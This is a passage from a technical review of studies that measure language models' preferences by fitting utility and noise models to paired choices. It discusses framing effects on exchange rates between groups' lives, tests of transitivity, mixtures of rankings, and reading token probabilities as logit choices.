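Mazeika and colleagues also found that the utility larger models assign to a lottery is close to the average utility of its possible outcomes. Less noise may make this pattern easier to see, but it can't create the pattern. The evidence therefore supports the claim that large models have fairly orderly preferences better than it supports the claim that small models lack them.

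A small model may have more preference cycles than a large one only because its choices are noisier. One could test this by raising the large model's sampling temperature until its choices are, on average, as divided as the small model's. When a model answers with a single letter, raising the temperature shrinks all its log odds by the same factor, as lowering $\beta$ does. If the two models then have equally many cycles, the original difference was probably due to noise. If the small model still has more, its preferences are less orderly in some other way.

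The same ambiguity affects *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which reuses the method but gives every outcome a variance of 1. It measures how "decisive" a model is by how far its predicted choice rates are from 50%, averaged over all pairs of 500 items. Training that raises this average may have strengthened the model's preferences or only made its answers more consistent.

### The dispute over ten American lives

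In an online discussion of the paper, a critic reran some of the exchange-rate experiments with the released code. The original questions asked, for example, whether the model would prefer that 600 people from one group or 500 from another are saved from terminal illness. The critic's version added to each option that the people in the other group die. GPT-4o's exchange rates moved much closer to 1:

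| Exchange rate for GPT-4o | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Japanese lives per Nigerian life | 1.87 | 1.21 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| Atheist lives per Muslim life | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The order of the groups stayed the same. Even with the original wording, the critic's rate of 6.2 was well below the published 10.

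The critic suspected that models interpret the original question as asking which news they would rather hear. News that an American has been cured of malaria also implies that an American had malaria, which is unusual and perhaps worrying. A model could therefore prefer the same news about a Nigerian without valuing the Nigerian's life more.

Mazeika replied that the questions were meant to be about the states of the world implied by news. He would not expect exactly the same utilities from the rewording, because it describes different states. He also pointed out that people fall terminally ill everywhere, and said that repeated runs gave nearly identical exchange rates. Repeated runs can rule out sampling error but don't show how the model understood the question. His reply is a reasonable defence of the measurements, but it weakens the claim about trading lives, because if the questions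 are about news, the answers don't show that GPT-4o would sacrifice ten Americans to save one Japanese person.

The gap between 6.2 and 1.7 comes mainly from framing. Rewording the question changed what the model chose, and no noise model fitted to the original answers could have predicted by how much. A gap comes from the noise model when different noise assumptions turn the same choice rates into different values. In the earlier worked example, switching from logit to probit moved an exchange rate only from 1.73 to 1.95. When choices are moderately divided, the wording of the question may matter much more than the link function.

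If the fitted curves for all countries have the same slope $a$, the logarithm of the exchange rate is $(b_X-b_Y)/a$. The rewording cut this logarithm by about 70% both for Japan against the United States and for Nigeria against Japan. That would happen if the gaps between countries, $b_X-b_Y$, stayed the same and the weight on the number of lives, $a$, more than tripled. But two rates are weak evidence for this explanation, and the cuts for the religions were unequal, at 81% and 44%.

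The robustness checks by Mazeika and colleagues are compatible with the critic's result. The fitted utilities stayed highly correlated when they translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typos, paraphrased the question, relabelled the options and placed the questions after long software logs. But exchange rates can change a lot while the correlation over many outcomes stays high. Suppose utilities have a standard deviation of 1 and saving ten times as many people adds 0.46 to an outcome's utility. If a new wording raised the utility of every outcome for one country by 0.14, that country's exchange rates would double. If shifts across all the outcomes were typically that size, the correlation would still be about 0.99.

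Other parts of the dispute do concern noise. The critic found that the fitted utilities sometimes put $600,000 above $800,000, and suggested fitting the logarithmic curve directly to the choices, which would require far fewer parameters. Mazeika preferred to fit each outcome separately in order to check whether the curve is right. He said that asking about every pair mostly corrects the order of the dollar amounts, which suggests that the misordering came from asking too few questions. Separate fits are a good way to check the curve, but if it is right, fitting it directly should give more precise exchange rates.

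Mazeika also reported that exchange rates move much closer to 1 when models reason before answering, and compared this to the difference between fast and slow thinking in people. Reasoning may well change a model's judgements, but it can also reduce position bias, as it seems to have done for the models Won and colleagues tested. Position bias can inflate exchange rates when researchers average over the two orders of the options. Reporting results for each order separately, with and without reasoning, would help distinguish these explanations.

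Asking GPT-4o to choose between saving ten Americans and one Japanese person would test the published rate more directly. If the rate is right, the averaged choices should split about evenly, whatever the link function. The test would also have to include nearby ratios, because position bias can keep the average near 50% over a wide range of ratios.

### Newer models and other questions

In October 2025 a blogger applied a similar method to newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued saving a white person from terminal illness an eighth as much as saving a Black person. GPT-5 valued most racial groups almost equally but valued white people a twentieth as much as the others. Grok 4 Fast valued all the groups roughly equally. Large exchange rates therefore occur in models other than GPT-4o, but these results share the weaknesses of the original method.

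Wording seems to matter a great deal here too. In one comparison of groups, Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" highest and "illegal aliens" second from the bottom, although the two terms describe the same people. It also valued undocumented immigrants about 7,000 times as highly as US immigration officers.

The size of such an extreme rate depends heavily on the noise model. Suppose a language model saves ten people over one from the same group 80% of the time. Under a probit model, an exchange rate of 7,000 then means that the language model saves one person from the favoured group over one from the other group 99.94% of the time. A logit model fitted to the same two percentages gives a rate of about 220,000. The language model strongly favours one group under both noise models, but there is little reason to believe either rate.

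Forced choice may contribute to these results. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested survey-style evaluations of language models' cultural values and found that small changes in method, such as adding or removing a neutral answer, can strongly affect the results. In a study of exchange rates, a model that values two groups equally could choose the neutral answer, so the researcher wouldn't have to guess this from the model picking the same letter when the options are swapped.

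Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, used the method to study GPT-5.1's preferences about teaching. He took 48 principles he had developed with a panel of experts and wrote three scenarios for each: one that follows the principle, one neutral and one that violates it. He asked GPT-5.1 about each of the 10,296 pairs ten times, so he didn't need a noise model to choose which pairs to ask about. The preferences were transitive in 99.78% of the triples he sampled, and the fitted utilities matched the majority choice in 92.79% of pairs.

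A useful baseline for these figures is a model that always prefers good teaching to neutral and neutral to bad, but chooses at random between scenarios of the same kind. Its preferences can form a cycle only when all three scenarios in a triple are of the same kind, which is true of about 11% of triples. This model would therefore be transitive about 97% of the time, or 99% if even splits don't count as preferences. Its three-level ranking would predict about 84% of pairs. GPT-5.1 does better on both measures, so it probably has a finer ranking, but the transitivity figure alone is weak evidence of one.

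Autenrieth also assumes that order effects mostly reflect indifference. If that is wrong, his averages understate GPT-5.1's weaker preferences, though the direction of each preference should still be right.

Anthropic's ranking of tasks by how often Claude Mythos Preview chose them amounts to a Borda score, so it requires no link function. The ranking shows which tasks the model tends to choose, but not how much more it values one task than another.

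### Preferences that do not work as incentives

A utility function that fits a model's forced choices well may predict little else about its behavior. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted probit utilities to the choices of seven language models about religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports and to translate texts, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. Each prompt had two versions, one with an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking and one with an outcome from the bottom third.

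Other language models judged the results without seeing the promised outcomes. Work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. Larger utility gaps didn't raise the win rate. Letting the models reason made no difference on the essay task, the only one where the researchers tried it.

When the prompt urged a model to make an effort, its work won 76.8% of comparisons against work done without this instruction, so the models could do better work and the judges could recognise it. The promised outcome could also matter, since work done when the prompt said success would fund something harmful won only 40.5% of comparisons against work for which the prompt named no outcome.

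A wrong link function is unlikely to explain the missing effect, because the main comparison used only the top and bottom thirds of each ranking, and the ranking is the part of a fit that depends least on the noise model. More likely, the cause is how the models treat such promises. They may not believe in the sponsor, or training may have taught them to write equally well for any harmless cause. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the fitted preferences are not desires that motivate behaviour as similar preferences would in people or animals.

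Their experiment tested effort, but preferences may still influence other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences predicted their donation advice and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Fitted utilities may therefore predict what a model will recommend or decline better than how hard it will work.

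## Tests of whether a language model's choices fit any noisy ranking

Each family of noise models allows only certain combinations of choice rates among three options. If the observed rates are not among them, every model in the family is wrong, whatever its link function.

### What each condition rules out

Suppose a language model chooses A over B 90% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. The table shows how often it must then choose A over C.

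| Family of noise models | A over C at least | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed utilities plus independent noise of equal spread, with or without a fixed share of random answers | 90% | strong transitivity |
| Probit with any variances and correlations | 80% | moderate transitivity |
| Any model that draws a utility for every option and picks the highest | 70% | mixture condition |
| One ranking, with a different error rate for each pair but never above half | 50% | weak transitivity |

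Under moderate transitivity, if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least as often as the smaller of those two rates. He and Natenzon (2023) prove in *Moderate Utility* that this condition holds, apart from borderline cases, exactly when the choice rate depends on the utility gap divided by a distance between the two options. In a probit model, this distance is the standard deviation of the difference between their noise terms. The utility gap from A to C is the sum of the gaps from A to B and from B to C, while the distance from A to C is at most the sum of the corresponding distances. The ratio for A and C therefore can't be smaller than both of the other ratios. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) lists the tremble model among those that satisfy the condition.

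The mixture condition follows from counting occasions. If A ranks below B on 10% of occasions and B ranks below C on 20%, A can rank below C on at most 30%. This applies to any mixture of rankings, including logit and probit models, because they draw a utility for each option. A mixture can still produce a majority cycle, as an earlier example showed. Conversely, some choices fit a single ranking but no mixture. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, gives an example in which A is chosen over B 90% of the time, B over C 90%, and A over C 60%. These rates could come from a chooser who ranks A > B > C but finds A and C hard to compare. Under any mixture, A would be chosen over C at least 80% of the time.

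People often violate strong transitivity. He and Natenzon describe an experiment in which prison inmates in Michigan judged which of two rectangles was larger. The inmates picked the larger one 85% of the time when the smaller one had a similar shape, but only 67% when it had a different shape, although the two smaller rectangles had equal areas. Moderate transitivity usually holds in such experiments. If a language model violates only strong transitivity, some pairs may just be harder for it to compare than others.

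### Seven open models and four tasks

Chawla and colleagues tested seven open-weight language models (which anyone can download) with 7 to 35 billion parameters. In each of four tasks, the models compared every pair from a set of 50 items. The tasks were to choose the funnier joke, the person to sacrifice in a runaway-car dilemma, the larger US city, or the isotope with the longer half-life. The researchers used four prompts per task, listed each pair in both orders and labelled the options with random letters.

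They then ranked the items by Borda score (average win rate). For every three items, they measured how far the rate of choosing the top item over the bottom one fell short of the larger of the other two rates. Sampling error produces some shortfall even if strong transitivity holds. To estimate how much, they fitted a curve, constrained only to never fall, that converts a difference in Borda scores into a choice rate. They simulated 1,000 data sets from this curve and compared the average shortfall in the simulated data with that in the real data.

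The real shortfall was significantly larger for nearly every combination of model and task, and remained so when the researchers looked at each prompt and each order separately. In 26 of the 27 combinations they list, the typical excess was between 1 and 9 percentage points. The significance levels are approximate, because a difference in Borda scores approximates a utility gap well only when the utilities are fairly close.

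### One ranking with unequal noise

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single utility, "however noisy", can explain these results, but their test rules out only a single utility with noise of equal spread for every option. As an earlier example showed, a chooser with one utility for each option, and so one ranking, can break strong transitivity if the noise is larger for some options than for others. The probit model of Mazeika and colleagues lets the noise vary in this way, so a failure of strong transitivity does not refute it.

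Unequal noise is plausible here. A language model may have learned New York's population well and Denver's poorly, in which case its answers about Denver would vary more.

No probit model can produce a majority cycle, however unequal or correlated its noise. Chawla and colleagues detail one such cycle, in which OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B usually sacrifices a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. But their main measure counts cycles together with milder failures, such as a choice rate of 90% where strong transitivity requires at least 95%. They don't report how common cycles are, so most of the excess could come from unequal noise.

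Testing moderate transitivity would help settle this, because a clear failure would also rule out unequal normal noise. The test can be hard to pass. He and Natenzon count the possible orderings of the choice rates among five options, and find that moderate transitivity allows fewer than one in 17 of those that weak transitivity allows.

Giving up strong transitivity also makes estimation harder. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that estimates of choice rates can become increasingly accurate as the number of options grows under strong transitivity, but not under the moderate or weak conditions. Under the weaker conditions, researchers need many answers to each question or an extra assumption, such as normal noise.

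### What the mixture model finds

Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixture of logit models with up to five components. They tested it by splitting the pairs into five groups and predicting the answers for each group from the answers for the other four. In most combinations of language model and task, the mixture predicted at least as well as a single logit model, with or without random answers. It improved predictions most for the half-lives and the car dilemmas.

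The car dilemmas come from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decided whom a self-driving car should spare. The researchers also fitted the mixture to these human answers. The largest component, with 59% of the weight, favors children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, favors doctors and executives over them. The remaining 15% has no clear interpretation. Google's Gemma 4 31B has a single component, which resembles the largest human one (a rank correlation of 0.68). The older Gemma 3 12B has two main components that match neither human pattern, including one that favors sparing pregnant women but sacrificing children in strollers.

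Components can also reflect confusion about facts. DeepSeek-R1 14B places Denver third among the 50 cities in two components with a combined weight of 41%, and 41st in its largest component. If the components otherwise agree, Denver should beat the 10th city about 41% of the time, and the 35th city about as often. A single ranking with a wide normal spread for Denver would predict a higher rate against the 35th. Chawla and colleagues did not compare the mixture with such a model, so the mixture's better predictions don't show that several rankings explain the choices better than unequal noise does.

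Their own results suggest that mixtures are not the whole explanation. The table lists the effective number of components alongside the typical excess shortfall from strong transitivity. The effective number is 1 when one component has all the weight and 2 when two share it equally.

| Model and task | Effective components | Excess shortfall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, half-lives | 1.00 | 7.7 |
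| Gemma 3 12B, half-lives | 1.00 | 4.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Moral Machine | 1.00 | 3.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B, jokes | 3.12 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, half-lives | 4.08 | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, Moral Machine | 4.89 | 7.8 |

In eight combinations, including the first three rows, the fit found only one component. The choices in all eight violated strong transitivity, which a single logit model with random answers always satisfies. Something other than a mixture must explain these violations, unless the fit missed some components.

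The high counts also need caution because the fit allows at most five components and, in simulations, recovered up to four well but did worse with five. A count of 4.89 may mean that the model has more than five rankings, or that some of the components reflect a different kind of noise. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate several rankings from correlated noise. They also have no independent evidence that the components are real, and suggest looking for them in the models' written reasoning or internal activity.

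### Sixty sets of moral choices

Wasson and colleagues tested whether a language model's moral choices fit any ranking at all. Their questions cover violations of seven moral principles, such as physical care, loyalty and fairness, which form 21 pairs. Each model produced twelve sets of 21 choice rates, one set for each combination of six severity levels and two presentation orders. The researchers took each rate from the probabilities the model gave to "1" and "2" as its first token, so the rates have no sampling error.

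Each set was tested in three ways. The first column of results counts the sets in which the majority choices form a ranking. The second counts those in which every choice follows that ranking at least 90% of the time. The third counts those that fit some mixture of the 5,040 possible rankings.

| Model | One ranking | One ranking, at least 90% | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 | 5 |
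| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 36 of 60 | 8 | 13 |

Thirty-six of the 60 sets formed a ranking, far more than expected by chance. If a coin flip determined the majority in each pair, only 0.24% of sets would form a ranking.

All 13 sets that fit a mixture of rankings also fit a single ranking. The other 24 sets contain majority cycles, and none of them fits a mixture. This is a problem for the idea that cycles come from combining several rankings, since that idea was meant to explain these 24 sets.

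But the mixture test is very strict. At least three of the eight sets with 90% agreement fail it. Rates of 99.9%, 99.9% and 99.7% would fail, because the first two require the third to be at least 99.8%, even though a model with those rates clearly has a ranking. Wasson and colleagues report whether each set passes but not how far it is from the nearest mixture, so the count of 13 may make the choices look more disorderly than they are.

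### How position bias can create a cycle

Both studies examined each order of the options separately so that averaging wouldn't hide order effects. But fixing the order does not remove position bias and can create cycles.

Suppose A, B and C have utilities of 7, 12 and 0, and the model follows a logit rule that adds 10 to the utility of whichever option comes first. In the original order, C always comes before A and B, and A comes before B.

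| Choice | Original order | Reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 99% | under 0.1% | 49.7% |
| B over C | 88% | nearly 100% | 94% |
| A over C | 5% | nearly 100% | 52% |

In the original order, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No mixture of rankings fits these rates, because A would have to beat C at least 87% of the time. Averaging the rates from the two orders recovers the true ranking of B, A and C. With a constant position bias, the averaged rate still rises with the utility gap, so the averages satisfy strong transitivity.

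Position bias could therefore explain some of the cycles that Wasson and colleagues found. Swapping the order usually changed the ranking or the violations, sometimes drastically. At the fourth severity level, Gemini ranked violations of physical care as the worst in one order and the least bad in the other, and the rest of the ranking largely reversed too.

Chawla and colleagues' controls have a related gap. Their combined data contain both orders equally often, so constant position bias can't explain the violations there, but differences between prompts could. Looking at a single prompt and order removes those differences, but position bias could still matter. A better test would keep the prompt fixed and average over the two orders.

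### What pooling creates and what it corrects

Wasson and colleagues also averaged all twelve sets for each model. The averages for four of the five models fit both a single ranking and a mixture, and all four ranked physical care first and loyalty last. Gemini's average fit a mixture, although none of its twelve sets did.

Averaging can produce such a fit because it moves rates towards the middle. Suppose that in one set A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A, and that every result is reversed in the other set. Neither set fits a mixture, but their average is 50% for every pair, which does fit one. If every set fits a mixture, the average does too, because the mixtures can be combined.

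For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the ranking from the averages doesn't appear in any of the twelve sets. Wasson and colleagues say the same of GPT-5.2, but their detailed results show that ranking for GPT-5.2 at the fourth severity level, in both orders. They call the rankings from the averages an artefact. That is a fair warning about averaging over severity levels, which combines different violations of each principle, but averaging over orders can remove a bias unrelated to morality. The study averaged over both together, so it doesn't show how many of the sets would have formed rankings after averaging over orders alone.

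Pooling prompts could also affect the mixture model of Chawla and colleagues, which uses only the total number of wins for each pair. Half of their prompts for the joke task give the language model the role of a comedian. If the language model has one ranking as a comedian and another without a role, the mixture model may fit two rankings even though each prompt produces only one. One test would be to fit the mixture model to data from a single prompt and check whether the separate rankings remain.

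Si describes the same difficulty in data pooled from many people. In one experiment, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time and KitKat over fruit snacks 61% of the time. These rates violate strong transitivity, but they could come from a population in which everyone has a firm ranking and 39% rank fruit snacks first. They also satisfy moderate transitivity, so a single ranking with unequal noise would fit too. In two human data sets, Si found that differences between people explained the violations better than differences in how hard the comparisons were.

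### Why the two studies disagree

Chawla and colleagues, whose results favour mixtures, asked whether a mixture predicts better than a single logit model, while Wasson and colleagues, whose results mostly reject mixtures, asked whether any mixture fits exactly. Both can be right, because a mixture that doesn't fit exactly may still predict better than a single logit model. Every mixture of logit models with trembles is also a mixture of rankings, so any set of rates that fails the mixture test would rule out Chawla and colleagues' model as an exact description.

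How the researchers obtained the choice rates may also matter. For a model that answers directly, the share of sampled answers at temperature 1 approaches the first-token probability, so the two methods should agree apart from sampling error. But some of Chawla and colleagues' models, such as DeepSeek-R1, reason before they answer, which can amount to drawing a new ranking on each run. Wasson and colleagues switched reasoning off, so they couldn't observe this source of variation. The studies also have no language model in common and use different tasks, with one comparing 50 people in car dilemmas and the other comparing seven moral violations.

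I think the difference between relative and exact tests explains most of the disagreement, but the existing results can't confirm this. Applying the mixture test to Chawla and colleagues' data, with an allowance for sampling error, would help. Si provides a suitable test, which measures the distance between the observed rates and the nearest rates that a mixed population could produce. The usual bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by resampling the data, can fail because the set of possible rates has edges and corners, so Si uses a modified procedure that remains valid there.

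### Testing one link function at a time

Researchers who want to use a logit or equal-spread probit model can also test it directly. Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, ask whether any set of utilities fits the data under a given link function. They fit utilities to half of the answers and use the other half to measure the error. If the fitted rate for a pair is $q$, and one option wins $z$ of the $k$ remaining comparisons, the pair contributes

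$$\frac{z(z-1)}{k(k-1)}-\frac{2qz}{k}+q^2$$

On average, this equals $(p-q)^2$, where $p$ is the true choice rate. Squaring the difference between $z/k$ and $q$ would count sampling error as a bad fit. With 20 answers and a true rate of 75%, even a perfect fit would appear to be off by about 10 percentage points.

The test adds up these contributions and compares the total with a threshold from simulations in which the model is true. When every pair is compared, quadrupling either the number of options or the number of answers per pair roughly halves the smallest average error the test can reliably detect.

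Makur and Singh applied the test to votes from a leaderboard that compares chatbots. For the nine or so chatbots that appeared most often, both the logit and the probit model fitted well. With 21 chatbots, about 60% of random splits of the data exceeded the threshold. This suggests that a model can fit a small group of options but not a larger one. The theory behind the test assumes that no choice rate is too close to 0 or 1, which is a problem for language models that almost always give the same answer.

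### The economists' case for testing axioms

Some economists would test rationality before choosing any model of utilities. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, points out that many theorems in decision theory are "if and only if" results, in which choices satisfy certain axioms exactly when some utility function could have produced them. A language model whose choices satisfy the axioms has therefore passed every test of that kind of rationality that the same data allow. Researchers also don't need to know the right answers to run these tests, and they can generate as many questions as they like. Andrews applies this approach to probability judgements and to spending and portfolio choices, but it also works for paired choices. For example, He and Natenzon prove that choice rates satisfy weak transitivity exactly when they fit a single ranking whose error rates may differ from pair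 to pair.

Andrews recommends giving the language model a fixed role within each batch of questions, since a comedian and an accountant need not share preferences. But he would count inconsistent answers to two wordings of the same question as a violation. By this standard, Chawla and colleagues should separate the prompts that assign a role from those that don't, but may combine different wordings of the same request.

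A model can satisfy the axioms and still have terrible goals, as Andrews stresses. A model with coherent values can also violate the axioms if the researcher asks each question only once, because noise alone can produce a cycle. The researcher needs repeated answers, or the probabilities behind them, to tell accidental cycles from real ones.

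## Choice probabilities read from inside a language model

Economists estimate people's choice probabilities because they cannot observe them directly. A language model computes its probabilities before it answers, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can record them, as Wasson and colleagues did for their tests of moral rankings. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster show that a language model draws tokens according to a logit model, and they use the recorded probabilities to measure utility. If they are right, researchers studying language models may no longer need to guess the noise model.

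### Drawing a token as a logit choice

Before each token, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Machine learning researchers call these scores "logits", whereas in economics the logit model is the formula that turns scores into probabilities, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. If token $i$ has score $s_i$ and the sampling temperature is $\tau$, the software picks it with probability

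$$P(i)=\frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

Buchanan and Foster prove that this is the same as adding independent Gumbel noise, multiplied by $\tau$, to every score and taking the highest total. With two letters and a score gap of $d=s_A-s_B$, the proof is short:

$$P(A)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-\varepsilon}e^{-e^{-\varepsilon}}\,e^{-e^{-(\varepsilon+d/\tau)}}\,d\varepsilon=\int_0^\infty e^{-t(1+e^{-d/\tau})}\,dt=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d/\tau}}$$

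In the first integral, $e^{-\varepsilon}e^{-e^{-\varepsilon}}$ is the density of the noise on A, and the remaining factor is the probability that B's total is below A's. Substituting $t=e^{-\varepsilon}$ gives the second integral. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) contains the same result, that the scale of the noise at a single step equals the sampling temperature.

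McFadden had to assume Gumbel noise when he modelled people's choices, but with a language model the sampling software guarantees it. Reading the model's scores directly, rather than estimating probabilities from repeated samples, also removes sampling error, which is a particular problem for near-certain choices.

The equivalence requires the software to draw from all the tokens. Settings called top-*p* and top-*k* restrict the draw to the most likely ones, as *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) explains. If top-*p* is 0.9 and one letter has a probability of 95%, the other letter never appears, and the utility gap estimated from a count of answers would be infinite. Buchanan and Foster therefore set top-*p* to 1.

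### Risk aversion as a ratio of two slopes

In their main task, a language model chooses between two investment portfolios. The prompt gives each portfolio's expected return $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, both in percent, and asks for a single letter. Buchanan and Foster assume that the value of a portfolio is

$$V=\mu-\omega R,\qquad R=\sigma^2+\mu^2$$

where $\omega$ is risk aversion (on a different scale from the $\omega$ in the earlier gambles). The value gap between two portfolios changes in a straight line as $\omega$ rises, so this formula avoids the fault that makes very risk-averse choosers seem to gamble more.

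They also assume that scores are proportional to values, apart from a constant that is the same for every token in a prompt. If each unit of value adds $\kappa$ to the score, the log odds of choosing A over B are

$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=\frac{\kappa}{\tau}\,\Delta\mu-\frac{\kappa\omega}{\tau}\,\Delta R$$

where $\Delta\mu$ and $\Delta R$ are the differences between the two portfolios. A regression across many pairs gives one slope for return and another for risk. Dividing the risk slope by the return slope and changing the sign gives $\omega$. Both slopes contain $\kappa/\tau$, so the temperature cancels, and so does $\kappa$. For an open-weight model, the researcher can regress the score gaps themselves, which don't depend on the temperature at all.

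### Twelve models choosing portfolios

Buchanan and Foster tested seven open-weight models by reading their scores on 680 pairs of portfolios. For five closed models, they had to estimate the slopes from their answers, so they asked about each of 400 pairs 20 times in each order at temperature 1. None of the models reasoned before answering.

Reading the scores also makes it easy to correct for position bias by averaging the log odds from the two option orders. The average always exists because recorded scores are always finite. The correction works even if the bias differs from pair to pair.

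The table gives the estimates and three of the paper's tests of stable preferences, on which 1 is a perfect score.

| Model | Risk aversion | Scale $\kappa$ | Transitivity | Identical options | Added option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.003 | 0.632 | 0.983 | 0.001 | 0.322 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.003 | 0.311 | 0.957 | 0.014 | 0.644 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.004 | 1.482 | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
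| Ministral 3 8B | 0.011 | 0.098 | 0.994 | 0.088 | 0.824 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.008 | 0.249 | 0.986 | 0.797 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.009 | 0.039 | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.005 | 0.162 | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.763 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.004 | 0.393 | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.005 | 0.284 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 0.007 | 0.381 | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
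| GPT-4o mini | 0.004 | 0.488 | 1.000 | 0.008 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.004 | 1.044 | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.802 |

All twelve models are risk averse, but their estimated risk aversion varies by a factor of nearly four. A chooser with a risk aversion of 0.0059 would be indifferent between a portfolio with a 12% return and a 35% standard deviation and one with an 8% return and a 25% standard deviation. The estimates for Ministral, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o are above 0.0059, so these four should usually choose the safer portfolio, and the other eight the riskier one.

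The ratio is useful because $\kappa$ varies much more than risk aversion does. Gemma 4 and Llama 3.1 70B have similar risk aversion, but Gemma's $\kappa$ is nine times as large. If both had a risk aversion of 0.0045, Gemma would choose the riskier portfolio in this example 80% of the time and Llama 54%. Someone comparing the choice rates could easily conclude that the models have different attitudes to risk.

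### Six tests of stable preferences

The other three tests concern completeness, monotonicity and continuity. The completeness score is the probability that a model answers with one of the letters offered. It is above 0.9 for every model except Llama 3.1 70B, which puts about a quarter of its probability on other tokens. Every model gets a perfect score for monotonicity, which requires it to favour a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk. Every model also passes the continuity test, which improves one portfolio in small steps, from worse than a second portfolio to better than it, and checks that the model's preference switches along the way.

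The transitivity test uses only sets of three portfolios in which the model prefers A to B and B to C, or the reverse, and checks whether its choice between A and C is consistent with those preferences. A coin flip would pass half the time, so most of these scores are impressive. But they come from choices averaged over both presentation orders, so they don't show that the choices in either order alone are transitive.

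The weakest results are for identical options and added options. In the identical-options test, both letters stand for the same portfolio, so each should have a probability of 50%. The added-options test includes a third portfolio that is worse than both originals, which should leave the odds between the originals unchanged. Both scores equal $2/(1+f)$, where $f$ is the odds of the favoured letter over the other for identical options, and the factor by which the odds change for added options. On added options, Gemma 4 scores 0.122, which corresponds to a fifteenfold change in the odds, and Llama 3.1 8B scores 0.920, which corresponds to a change of 17%.

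In Buchanan and Foster's data, position decided 14% of the open-weight models' choices between a riskier portfolio with a higher return and a safer one with a lower return. It decided 42% when the two portfolios had equal value under the fitted formula. These results don't support their argument that position bias has no economic consequences because models show it only when the portfolios are identical.

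### Training a known risk attitude into a model

They also trained Llama 3.1 8B to have a chosen level of risk aversion. For each training pair, they calculated the score gap the formula implies and adjusted the network's weights to bring the actual gap closer to it. They then estimated risk aversion from new pairs. The estimate was 0.000087 for a target of 0.0001 and 0.00456 for a target of 0.0045. Both estimates are close to their targets, but the targets lie outside the 95% confidence intervals implied by the paper's standard errors.

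This is like a simulation with a known true value. It shows that the estimator works on a model trained to satisfy the estimator's assumptions, but not that ordinary language models satisfy them.

Even in a trained model, a good fit on pairs is little evidence of a good fit on larger menus. An earlier version of the training, which focused on the score gaps, also reached the target of 0.0001, and the formula explained 99.97% of the variation in the gaps. Yet the model scored only 0.36 on added options, equivalent to a more than fourfold change in the odds. After Buchanan and Foster changed the training to penalise such shifts, the score rose to 0.95.

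### From scores to values

Token sampling is exactly equivalent to the logit model, but on a single menu, any positive choice probabilities fit that model. We can write them as a softmax by setting each option's score to $\tau$ times the logarithm of its probability. This works for a language model, a person or a loaded die, so the fit can't show that the scores represent what the chooser values.

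The claim about values also depends on the scores reflecting one stable utility, with the same $\kappa$ on every menu and in every prompt. Buchanan and Foster state this assumption and present the six axioms as restrictions to test, not as consequences of how language models work.

We can know exactly how a network turns scores into probabilities without knowing how its scores depend on its values. Suppose a network gives A a score lead of 1.10 when A is worth 0.67 units more than B, and a lead of 4.60 when A is worth 2.33 units more. At temperature 1, it chooses A 75% of the time in the first case and 99% in the second. These choices match a probit model of its values at both points, although the software samples letters by an exact logit rule. So we couldn't tell from the scores whether the logit or the probit exchange rate is right in the earlier example about saving lives.

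The paper's robustness checks suggest that $\kappa$ isn't constant. The main estimates come from pairs selected to differ widely in return and risk. When Buchanan and Foster drew pairs at random instead, the estimate of $\kappa$ rose by 7–47% for all seven open-weight models. This would happen if scores level off as the value gap grows. The formula also explained less of the variation in the score gaps (48–71%, down from 89–98%), though perhaps partly because there was less variation to explain.

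The estimates of risk aversion changed by at most 12%. They are more robust because they depend mainly on which pairs leave the model indifferent, and levelling off at large gaps doesn't change which pairs those are.

### Changes of wording, order and task

The Gumbel noise describes how the answer varies when the prompt stays the same. If the researcher changes the wording or swaps the options, the scores themselves change, and the equivalence doesn't predict by how much.

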